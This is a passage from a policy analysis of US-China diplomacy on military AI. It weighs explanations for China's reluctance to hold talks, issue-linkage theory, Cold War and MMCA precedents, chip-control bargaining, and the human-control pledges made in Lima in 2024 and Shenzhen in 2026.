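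*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) finds that no binding treaty governs AI and that the United States and China distrust each other. In its AI Action Plan, Washington speaks of "winning the AI race". To that end, Xiao writes, the United States has tightened export controls and foreign investment screening and put Chinese firms on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Washington describes these as security measures. Xiao says that to China they look like an attempt to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony, and that the mistrust leaves little room for talks.

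Xiao still supports limited cooperation. She proposes that each country identify the areas where cooperation is impossible and stop expanding them. Outside those areas, they could exchange safety principles and good practices, and they should keep official channels open during crises. In a later Tsinghua collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she included military AI among the subjects for confidence-building and asked Washington for "a shift in mindset".

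Her 2026 essay is less convincing about China's role. She writes that China has repeatedly shown it is open to dialogue on AI safety, but she does not mention the PLA's refusals. In a security dilemma each side fears the other, and Chinese secrecy frightens Americans too. Allen, for example, complains that the United States knows very little about how the PLA tests its AI.

Qi thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term because both countries hope to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour, not just to protect what they have. If he is right, the PLA would still want the advantage even if Washington persuaded Beijing that it had no hostile intentions.

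A broader version of the containment argument concerns the whole relationship. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Chinese officials said in 2024 that the two countries should stabilise their political relations before taking up nuclear issues. Freeman and McFarland likewise report that Beijing sees crisis hotlines as a distraction from the "root cause" of instability, which it considers to be Washington's failure to respect China's political system and core interests. On this view, China would discuss military AI only when relations were good, whatever the merits of the talks.

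American conduct gave Chinese officials reasons for doubt, much of it shortly before or during the period when the Pentagon was asking about AI:

- **2018:** Washington imposed sanctions over the PLA's purchase of Russian arms, and China called off talks between the two joint staffs. The sanctions also covered Li Shangfu, who later became defence minister.
- **2019:** The Pentagon withdrew its support for nuclear dialogues that mixed officials and outside experts, because the official talks were not progressing.
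- **December 2020:** The PLA failed to attend a maritime safety meeting after a quarrel over its agenda. The US commander in the region said China "does not honour its agreements". A Chinese analyst told International Crisis Group that the Americans had refused every Chinese request beforehand.
- **2021:** Beijing took offence when Washington passed over the Chinese defence minister and asked for a more senior general.

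The December 2020 quarrel suggests a more ordinary reason for China's refusals to discuss AI. The two militaries had argued about agendas for years. The Americans wanted the maritime meetings to cover technical safety, while the PLA wanted to use them to protest against American patrols. Keeping the other side's topic off the agenda was a normal bargaining move, and the PLA may have seen no reason to concede on AI either.

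The United States also sent a mixed message about AI itself. CNAS's 2023 study of US-China competition and military AI recommended "bold action" to constrain China's progress in military AI and, in the same list, negotiations with China to reduce its risks. Sullivan writes that he worked hard to keep the American lead and that intense competition is why diplomacy is essential. Both positions are coherent and have Cold War precedents. But a PLA officer could reasonably wonder whether a government that wanted to slow Chinese AI would use safety talks for the same purpose.

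### The preference for the United Nations

Chinese officials usually point to the UN as the place to discuss military AI. In June 2024, shortly after the two countries' defence ministers met in Singapore without discussing the subject, a senior PLA officer accused the United States of putting AI into weapons "as quickly and extensively as possible". The officer, quoted anonymously in the South China Morning Post's *Can US and China overcome mutual mistrust to agree rules*, then described China's efforts through the UN and through China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. The foreign ministry takes a similar position on nuclear weapons. Its *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) opens with general principles, including opposition to "cold-war mentality" and support for a UN-centred approach, before it reaches any measures.

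Beijing has plausible reasons for holding back. In Wu's history of the test bans, the superpowers wrote the rules after they had finished testing. A UN process at least gives China a part in the drafting. A commentary in China-US Focus says many in China see the American-led framework for AI as an exclusive club. American policy has probably reinforced this view, since the July 2025 AI Action Plan told US agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

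In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) find that the two governments disagree about how far the UN should set and oversee the rules. This difference is clearer than any gap in the support each has there. China may have more supporters at the UN, which is sometimes given as a reason it prefers to work there, but the United States has had many too. Camp and Bachman count 55 countries behind the American Political Declaration on military AI, and in 2024 each government cosponsored a resolution on AI at the General Assembly.

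China could prefer the UN for writing general rules and still hold bilateral talks with the United States. If it saw the UN as a substitute for those talks, it would likely turn down American offers and redirect them to UN forums in New York or Geneva.

### How the explanations fit what happened

| Explanation | PLA refusals, about 2020-21 | Diplomats at Geneva, May 2024 | Nuclear pledge, November 2024 | Leaders' agreements, 2026 |
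|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Good fit | Good fit: no PLA officers there to question | Good fit: nothing to disclose | Partial fit: incident reports would disclose something |
| Safer patrols | Partial fit: the PLA joined other crisis talks | No bearing | Good fit: no effect on patrols | Good fit so far: no known rules for drones near China |
| Free credit | Good fit | Good fit: attending cost little | Partial fit: more than a year of negotiation | Weak fit: a channel brings continuing duties |
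| Limited authority | Good fit | Good fit: the ministry could talk but not bind the PLA | Good fit: Xi agreed to it | Good fit: Xi agreed to them |
| Containment | Partial fit: the harshest chip controls came later | Good fit: China raised export controls | Weak fit: the controls were in force | Weak fit: the rivalry continued |
| Preference for the UN | Good fit | Partial fit: China promoted the UN, but in a bilateral meeting | Weak fit as a substitute | Weak fit as a substitute |

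The 2026 agreements count most strongly against the idea that China would deal with military AI only through the UN. They also count against the narrow containment argument that American efforts to win would keep China away from talks. Hegseth talked about running "the fastest" in the same month that the leaders agreed to a dialogue. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Washington also tightened a ban on Chinese companies around the time of the November agreement. China went ahead anyway. Containment seems to have influenced what Chinese officials wanted to discuss more than whether they would take part.

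The events of 2026 better support the broader argument, that political relations must improve first. The year's agreements all came out of meetings between the two presidents, beginning with the AI dialogue they agreed to launch when Trump visited Beijing in May, his first trip to China in nine years. Chinese commentators treated that visit as an opening. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, Xiao Junyong (2026) named AI governance and strategic stability as the areas where the world expected the two countries to agree. But the argument is almost too easy to confirm, because leaders tend to sign agreements when they meet, and they tend to meet when relations are tolerable.

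Allen's argument is weaker now that an incident channel could oblige China to report embarrassing failures, which a speech at the UN does not require. But neither government has explained how the November pledge on human involvement would work, and nobody has yet shown that the channel carries reports about military systems. Allen could therefore still argue that China has so far gained much credit for commitments that have required little of it.

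The arguments from secrecy, patrols and limited authority hold up best, largely because the agreements leave out what China would avoid if those arguments were right. No public agreement requires the PLA to describe its testing or sets rules for drones near the Chinese coast. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, recommends something close to this approach in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). He would deepen the principles already agreed, "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues", because mutual transparency about strategic weapons is unlikely soon.

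China's attitude to talks may not have changed in 2026. It had raised AI with Trump in 2025, before American interest revived, so some of what looks like falling Chinese reluctance may be rising American willingness. The subject had also changed, from the PLA's weapons to criminals using dangerous commercial models, a subject China had less reason to avoid.

Public evidence cannot show whether PLA officers in 2020 feared exposing weaknesses, whether Chinese agencies disagreed, or whether the purge delayed anything. It may eventually indicate whether the main obstacle was that nobody below Xi could approve discussing military AI. If so, his agreements with Trump should have removed that obstacle, and AI should start to appear in ordinary meetings between the two militaries. If PLA officers still keep it off the agenda despite Xi's approval, the reason would more likely be secrecy or a wish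 to keep American patrols risky.

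## Keeping cooperation apart from rivalry

Even when China's leaders approve talks, an unrelated dispute can end them. China cancelled its maritime safety meetings with the Pentagon in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan, although nothing had gone wrong at sea. Talks on military AI would face the same danger unless the two governments can keep them at least partly separate from their other disputes, an arrangement that Gardels, in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, calls "a partnership of rivals".

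American presidents have disagreed about whether cooperation can be kept apart from rivalry. In a February 1969 letter, later printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, Richard Nixon wrote that the previous administration had tried to insulate agreements with Moscow from conflicts elsewhere. He thought this might be sound for practical matters like scientific exchanges, but on the crucial issues he did not believe that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another could last long together. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on his first meeting with the Soviet ambassador that month records a milder position. Nixon said that agreement on one issue did not have to wait until others were settled, though progress in one area was bound to affect the rest.

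Military AI could fit either of Nixon's categories, practical matters or crucial ones. A procedure for reporting a stray drone is a practical matter, while a limit on autonomous weapons would be a crucial one.

### How governments link issues

Linking issues can benefit both sides. If a trade deal would help one country a lot and hurt the other a little, and a migration deal would do the reverse, the two countries may sign both deals together when they would have signed neither on its own. Tollison and Willett (1979) set out this logic in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, but they thought most of the well-known cases were attempts by governments to carry their bargaining power from one area into another. Sebenius (1983) adds in *Negotiation arithmetic* that negotiators choose which issues to include, and that this choice can decide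 the outcome. Bessent made such a choice when he left chip controls out of his alert proposal.

Vaaßen (2022), in *The scope of international agreements*, describes three forms of linkage that the economist Giovanni Maggi distinguished:

- **Negotiation linkage:** governments bargain over two issues at once. An exchange of American chips for Chinese safety commitments would be an example.
- **Enforcement linkage:** a government that breaks its word on one issue pays a penalty on another. China's suspensions over Taiwan resemble this, because Beijing regards American arms sales and official visits as broken promises, though no agreement on military talks provides for such a penalty.
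- **Participation linkage:** a government threatens penalties on one issue to make another country join an agreement on a different one. For example, the economist William Nordhaus proposed import duties on countries that stay outside a climate agreement.

Most of the theory favours linking issues in one agreement, yet Maggi observed that governments usually keep their agreements separate. *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2023) explains this by uncertainty. In its model, two countries sign up before they know how well cooperation will suit them, and either can leave later. Separate, or "ringfenced", agreements let a country drop one issue and keep the other, while a linked agreement makes it keep or lose both.

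Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that a country gains 10 from each of two issues if things go well and loses 8 if they go badly, with even odds, and that outcomes are independent across issues and countries. A separate agreement survives only if both countries do well on it, which happens a quarter of the time, so it is worth 2.5 to each country, and two are worth 5.

Under a tied agreement, a country leaves only if both issues go badly for it, because a gain of 10 on one outweighs a loss of 8 on the other. Each country therefore stays three-quarters of the time. When its partner stays, a country gets 20 a quarter of the time, gets 2 half the time, and otherwise leaves with nothing, for an average of 6. Since the partner stays only three-quarters of the time, the tied agreement is worth 4.5, slightly less than the 5 from separate agreements. If a bad result means a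 loss of only 2, the tied agreement is worth 6.75 and the separate ones are still worth 5.

Tying the issues together keeps countries in agreements they would otherwise leave, which helps when the losses are small but hurts when they are large. An earlier version of the paper, *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (2019), also finds that linkage does worst when one issue is much more likely to succeed than the other. Warnings about dangerous military exercises would probably suit both Washington and Beijing in most years, and a deal on chips probably would not, so under the model the two are probably better kept apart. Vaaßen extended the model to shocks that hit both countries at once, as a crisis over Taiwan would, and found that these make linkage even less attractive.

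But the model leaves out a large part of the US-China problem. In the model, countries leave an agreement only when it has become bad for them. China has usually suspended talks to press the United States on other issues, and keeping the agreements in separate documents does not prevent that.

### When suspending talks pays

A simple condition, which is only an illustration, captures this kind of pressure. A state suspends talks when

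**p × g > v**

where *p* is the chance that suspension wins a concession, *g* is what the concession is worth to that state, and *v* is what the talks are worth to it.

Suppose China sees a 20 percent chance that suspending maritime talks would get Washington to call off an arms sale to Taiwan, and values that concession at 30. Its expected gain, p × g, is then 6. China suspends the talks if it values them at 4, but the United States, if it values them at 15, would not suspend them for the same expected gain.

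Washington would also be willing to give up something worth almost 15 to get the talks back. Chinese officials can work this out, and the more they believe it, the higher they will estimate p to be. The side that values a channel less can therefore use it as leverage, and American officials who say in public how badly they need a hotline may be putting it at greater risk. Washington could lower p by consistently refusing to make concessions to resume talks, or raise v by adding something to the talks that China wants.

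The condition leaves out at least two things. Most suspensions are temporary, so a government may lose only a few months of meetings rather than the whole value of the talks. A government can also benefit at home or among allies from showing anger publicly, even if it expects no concession.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is probably the best example of military rivals keeping cooperation apart from their rivalry. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other, and some had collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The negotiation itself took two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this speed to the naval staffs, who ran the talks as a practical discussion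 and kept them out of the political limelight.

The talks concluded in May 1972. That same month Nixon, who had doubted that confrontation and cooperation could coexist, ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports while Soviet ships were docked there. The Soviet leaders protested but still received him in Moscow, where the two navies' chiefs signed the agreement.

The agreement set rules for avoiding collisions and barred each side's captains from simulating attacks on the other's ships. According to FAS, its other main terms were that each side would normally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, pass information about incidents through its naval attachés, and meet the other once a year to review how the agreement was working. The first review led to a 1973 protocol in which both sides also promised not to simulate attacks on non-military ships.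 The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

The Incidents at Sea agreement came under strain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April 1980, while an American ship was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). Navy officials complained to the Soviet naval attaché, as the agreement provided. After two more incidents that month, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May.

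The agreement outlasted that quarrel and the Soviet Union. By 2016 the American and Russian navies had held 40 annual reviews in 44 years. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, called that spring's close passes by Russian aircraft "rare hiccups". Winkler, a naval historian, spoke at one of the reviews and may be inclined to think well of them, but the number of meetings is impressive on its own.

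The American and Soviet fleets both operated far from home and close to each other, so either side could lose a ship in a collision. Soviet admirals therefore had their own reason to keep the agreement. A PLA officer who thinks the risk of collision keeps American ships away from China's coast has much less reason to want a similar agreement.

### The maritime talks with China

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the Pentagon and China's defence ministry signed in January 1998, does much less than the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement it resembles. It sets up annual meetings and working groups on safety at sea and in the air, but contains no rules for how ships or aircraft should behave. The two militaries added voluntary rules for encounters in separate documents starting in 2014.

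The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) faced its first serious test in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Diplomats settled the crisis, and the two militaries did not hold a special MMCA meeting about it until September. In January 2010 China broke off military exchanges over an arms sale to Taiwan, and the maritime talks resumed that October. The Chinese military failed to attend a meeting in December 2020, but the working group met again in 2021. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, and they resumed in April 2024.

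In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take the MMCA as evidence that the two countries can sustain talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in attending. That reading is generous, because China has stopped the meetings when it was angry about Taiwan, even though their scope has always been narrow and they are supposed to happen every year. China has returned each time, so the MMCA is better evidence that talks can resume after a suspension than that they can avoid one.

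A forum that compares testing practices for military AI could probably be suspended for a year without much harm, but a channel for explaining that a drone has malfunctioned has to work during a crisis, when a suspension is most likely.

### The 2015 cyber understanding

The two governments have tried before to cooperate on a new technology while competing. They set up a working group on cyber security in 2013, but China suspended it in May 2014, after the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies.

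In the summer of 2015, American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, shortly before Xi was due in Washington for a state visit. Xi sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate. On 25 September, Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The understanding did not cover spying on governments, which neither side was willing to give up.

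In this case linkage helped to produce an agreement, because China faced the threat of sanctions if it refused. How much the agreement achieved is less clear. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful Chinese intrusions into the networks it watched had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi's reorganisation of the PLA and the American indictments may explain some of the decline.

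By late 2018, in the middle of a trade war, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The cyber talks also faded after 2017. American tariffs on Chinese goods may have weakened China's reason to comply, since a government that agrees under threat has less reason to keep its word once the threat has been carried out anyway. Stokes and Remler, in their essay for CNAS, call China's record of compliance poor. They treat this as a reason for vigilance but still favour talks on military AI.

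### Climate and the suspensions over Taiwan

The Biden administration tried to keep cooperation with China on climate change separate from the two countries' other disputes. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected this in September 2021. He told John Kerry, the American climate envoy, that climate cooperation could be an oasis, but that the desert around it would sooner or later swallow it. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, China signed a joint declaration with the United States anyway. Wang's warning was evidently meant to gain leverage in future negotiations, and did not rule out cooperation in the meantime.

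China acted on the warning on 5 August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The foreign ministry announced eight measures. It cancelled a call between regional military commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. It also suspended climate talks and four kinds of cooperation on migration and crime, including efforts against illegal drugs.

These channels came back at different speeds:

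| Channel | What China did | When it resumed | Known American concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspended, August 2022 | November 2022, after Biden and Xi met in Bali | None |
| Work against illegal drugs | Suspended, August 2022 | November 2023, at Woodside | Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensics institute |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled, August 2022 | January 2024 | None |
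| MMCA meetings | Cancelled, August 2022 | April 2024 | None |
| Arms control talks | Suspended, July 2024 | No second round announced by the end of 2024 | None |

The drug talks fit the condition p × g > v best. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that traffickers often make from Chinese chemicals, was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, so Washington valued the talks far more than Beijing did. China had long complained about the restrictions on the forensics institute and got them lifted.

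The military suspensions are harder to explain as bargaining. Pelosi had already left Taiwan when China announced them, so they could not have stopped the visit. China may have meant to discourage the next visit. In April 2023 her successor as speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei, but Taiwan's government reportedly preferred that arrangement. American arms sales continued. China's main gain was probably a public show of anger, for which it gave up only some meetings it did not much value.

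That explanation also fits what happened in July 2024, when China's foreign ministry said it was suspending talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, and China had shown little interest in another. By announcing a suspension, China gave up almost nothing and blamed Washington for the lack of talks.

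Biden and Xi made their nuclear pledge only four months later, after more than a year of negotiation, so work on it must have continued through the suspension. In the same month, China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart because of the same arms sales. China can evidently keep working on one subject while it halts talks on another in protest. In this case, the work it continued was on a short statement that the leaders had reason to want and that did not require delegations to meet regularly.

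The United States also links talks to other disputes. In February 2023 the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing in protest after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. This delayed talks that his own government had been asking for.

### Chips in exchange for safety

The most ambitious form of linkage on AI would be a direct trade, which Singer calls "chips for safety". The United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures. In theory, this is the kind of mutually beneficial linkage Tollison and Willett described, since each government would get what it most wants.

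Chinese officials came closest to seeking such a trade at the 2024 Geneva meeting, where they pressed for relief from the controls. American analysts and former officials mostly reject it. Singer thinks Washington should turn it down, as it did in 2024. Sullivan told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that controls on chips and chipmaking "should not be up for negotiation" because advanced AI brings military and intelligence advantages.

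MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, raise a different objection, which is that the AI dialogue should not be a negotiation at all. They want experts to exchange testing methods and ways of reducing risk, and each government to adopt whatever it finds useful without waiting for the other. They take the idea of such "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. One advantage they do not mention is that precautions adopted independently would stay in place even if one government walked out and the meetings stopped.

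They also warn Washington against using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, for instance by pressing China to give up open-source models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, agrees that the talks should not cover chip controls. He wants those controls tightened, and argues that this need not prevent cooperation on safety. Unlike MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants the talks to produce agreements that place some limits on AI development in both countries.

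The trade also has a practical weakness, because China could keep the chips even if it later broke its safety promises. The United States would have to trust those promises or find a way to check them. The chips may also be becoming less useful for bargaining. In November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, while it built up its own industry, according to Lawder and Chiacu. He thought the Chinese industry was probably many years behind. If so, China would still want better chips than the H200, but those are the chips Washington is least willing to sell.

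American officials say the controls are a matter of security, but The Wire China reports that they became part of the bargaining in trade talks during Trump's second term. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. China is not known to have promised anything on AI safety in return, so Washington gave up some of what it might have traded for such a promise.

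Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use a threat instead of a reward to secure a mutual agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI. They argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. The 2015 cyber understanding gives this idea some support, because a threat of sanctions did bring Xi to an agreement. It also shows the risk, because the promise did not hold up well when relations got worse. China can also apply pressure. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which are essential to many electronics and weapons.

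### The chip rule before the Shenzhen meeting

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested whether the two governments could keep cooperation apart from rivalry. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Huizhong Wu, 2026) reported that in late September they agreed on the AI incident channel and on a planned memorandum about crisis communication between their militaries. They also extended their trade truce by two months. In October Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and China's commerce ministry expressed "resolute opposition", according to *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026). The two militaries still held their crisis communication talks in early November.

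A more serious dispute followed on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power abroad. According to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), foreign data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion.

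The Chinese foreign ministry objected the next day that the rule went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but said it hoped to resolve the dispute through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

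Presidential and working-level talks both went ahead despite a direct quarrel about AI only days earlier. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while their officers held the MMCA talks in Shanghai. Bessent then announced the agreement on human involvement in major military action and said competition over AI would not affect it.

This is encouraging, but it was a fairly easy test. China was hosting the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders at which the two presidents met, so cancelling would have embarrassed Xi in front of his guests. The tariff truce was also close to expiring, and both governments expected to settle its future when Trump and Xi met again in Miami in mid-December. So v in the condition was unusually high for China. In addition, the dispute was about chips, whereas China's suspensions in 2010, 2022 and 2024 were all about Taiwan.

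The Trump administration also appears to have been practising linkage itself. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting them to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, the Associated Press reported. If so, part of the calm in relations came from American restraint on chips, and the November rule removed some of that restraint.

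Trump's role fits the argument in *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) that a president's independence may matter less for forcing links between issues than for resisting them. Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the issue to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Yet he blocked attempts to use security ties in the same way against Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, whose textiles also worried American manufacturers. The comparison is loose because these governments all depended on the United States for security and China does not. Still, Trump and Xi could both keep the November dispute away from their meeting because each had the authority to do so, and another president might choose differently.

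### What makes a channel last

A narrow scope seems to help, but it is not enough on its own, since the MMCA is as narrow as the 1972 naval agreement and has a much worse record. Regular meetings also help, because when officers expect to meet every year, neither side has to make a political decision to ask for the next meeting, but a government can still cancel it.

The two agreements differ most clearly in who benefits. Soviet admirals wanted safer encounters for their own ships, while many Chinese analysts think safer encounters mainly help American patrols. Stokes and Remler argue that military AI is the most tractable part of the AI agenda because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. They are probably right about false alarms and nuclear weapons, where either country could be the victim of the other's mistake. But rules for drones near the Chinese coast would face the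 same objection as the MMCA.

Publicity also makes a walkout more useful as a protest. The naval staffs who negotiated in 1971 and 1972 attracted little attention, and their successors took complaints to an attaché, so few people would have noticed a walkout. The Pentagon, by contrast, often complains in public when China refuses to meet, so Chinese leaders know that a refusal will be noticed in Washington and Taipei. Keeping quiet about a suspended channel would reduce its value as a protest, but Congress and the public would know less about whether the talks were working, and Allen could not have disclosed the PLA's refusals under such a policy.

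Control by working-level officers may be the hardest condition to reproduce with China. American and Soviet naval officers ran their agreement largely by themselves, but PLA officers have little freedom to do the same. Xi would probably have to approve a military AI channel once, in terms broad enough that officers could keep meeting without asking him again. The memorandum on crisis communication could provide that approval if it sets a schedule and names the officers responsible. If the channel instead has to be renewed at each summit, it will be exposed to any dispute between Trump and Xi at the time.

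## Pledges to keep humans in control of force

A pledge between two presidents is less vulnerable to diplomatic disputes than a series of meetings, because an angry government has less to cancel. Biden and Xi made a pledge about nuclear weapons in November 2024 and, by the American account, Trump and Xi added a wider one about military action in November 2026. Both pledges concern human control, the requirement that a person, not a machine, decides on the use of force. Governments disagree about how much that person must know and do, so the exact wording matters a great deal.

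### The nuclear pledge in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry included the same commitment in its own account. The White House also said the presidents had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase too vague to rule anything out.

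Officials usually agree on the wording of such a pledge before the leaders meet. The leaders then affirm it at the meeting, and each government publishes it in its readout, but nobody signs anything. When the same sentence appears in both readouts, outsiders can be fairly sure that both governments agreed to it, and neither can easily disown it later.

The Lima pledge took more than a year to negotiate. Shortly before the Woodside summit in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such promise at the summit. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. The pledge Biden and Xi made in Lima was close to Dean's request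 and did not mention drones.

The pledge is a political commitment with no legal force. The US Senate never voted on it, and a later president could drop it without breaking any law. Xi is in a stronger position to carry it out because he commands the PLA and can turn the pledge into an order, but whether he has done so is unknown. Neither government has published a definition of "the decision", instructions to its nuclear forces or a plan for working-level talks on the subject, and there seems to have been no public follow-up in the two years since.

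### Deciding to launch and believing a warning

Biden and Xi promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, in a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That covers the steps before a decision, such as reading satellite data and judging whether an attack is under way, and the steps after it, as officers pass on the order and crews carry it out.

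The best-known nuclear false alarm shows why the steps before a launch decision matter. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false and told his superiors it was a malfunction. If a machine had made that judgement, Soviet leaders might have received a confident warning with only minutes to respond. They would still have made the decision themselves, which would have complied with the wording of a statement like the one from Lima.

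The same is true of Allen's example of a false alarm from a Chinese AI system. If the weapons were nuclear and Xi gave the order himself, he would be keeping his promise to Biden even though he was acting on a machine's mistake. Under the 2022 wording, a person would at least have to be involved in producing the warning, though that person could also be wrong.

China may have preferred the narrower text because it doesn't cover warning systems. Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse a document from an international summit on military AI in Seoul, which contained the 2022 language on informing and executing. China did not publicly link its refusal to that passage, and the document covered much else. But the narrower text also left the American military more room to use AI in the work that comes before a decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which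 runs the American nuclear forces, wanted AI to help with that work. He said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

### American law and the UN votes

Congress put something similar into law five weeks after Lima. The defence authorization act that Biden signed on 23 December 2024 makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence does not cover carrying out the decision. The act's wording also mentions checking messages from commanders, which guards against forged or garbled orders. But it only states policy and sets no penalty. A stricter bill that several members of Congress proposed in 2023 would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control,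 but it did not pass.

At the UN, most countries wanted the nuclear powers to go further. In November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, with about 115 countries in favour and fewer than ten against. The full Assembly adopted it in December. The resolution called on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and to say so in their national policies. The United States voted against it, and China did not vote for it.

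Both governments did not support a UN text whose central idea they had endorsed a year earlier. This is especially awkward for China, which usually prefers to work through the UN. The most likely reason is that the resolution opened nuclear powers' doctrines to judgment by other countries. In Lima, Biden and Xi had chosen the wording themselves and had to explain it only to each other.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

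The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Lawder and Chiacu quote him giving at least two versions of the agreement in the same interview. The broader version was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's name for AI). He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said the two sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

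A military makes thousands of decisions a day, and the broader version would require a human to take part in every one that a machine makes. The narrower version covers only the decision to start a major operation, which is rare and which generals are unlikely to leave to software anyway.

The Chinese account contains neither. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention armed forces. Xinhua presents the statement as Xi's own view, whereas it says both sides agreed on a plan of action for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

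Xi had said nearly the same thing two months earlier. At the White House on 24 September, he told Trump that the two sides "should maintain human control over AI technologies", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He listed this alongside preventing misuse and making sure that AI serves human progress. The Shenzhen line reads like a shorter version of the same talking point, with no obvious new military commitment.

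Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026), includes the same sentence on AI and also does not mention its military use. According to the report, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". The Chinese officials it names are two senior party figures, the foreign minister and the vice premier who handles trade. The list is incomplete, but it includes no PLA officer.

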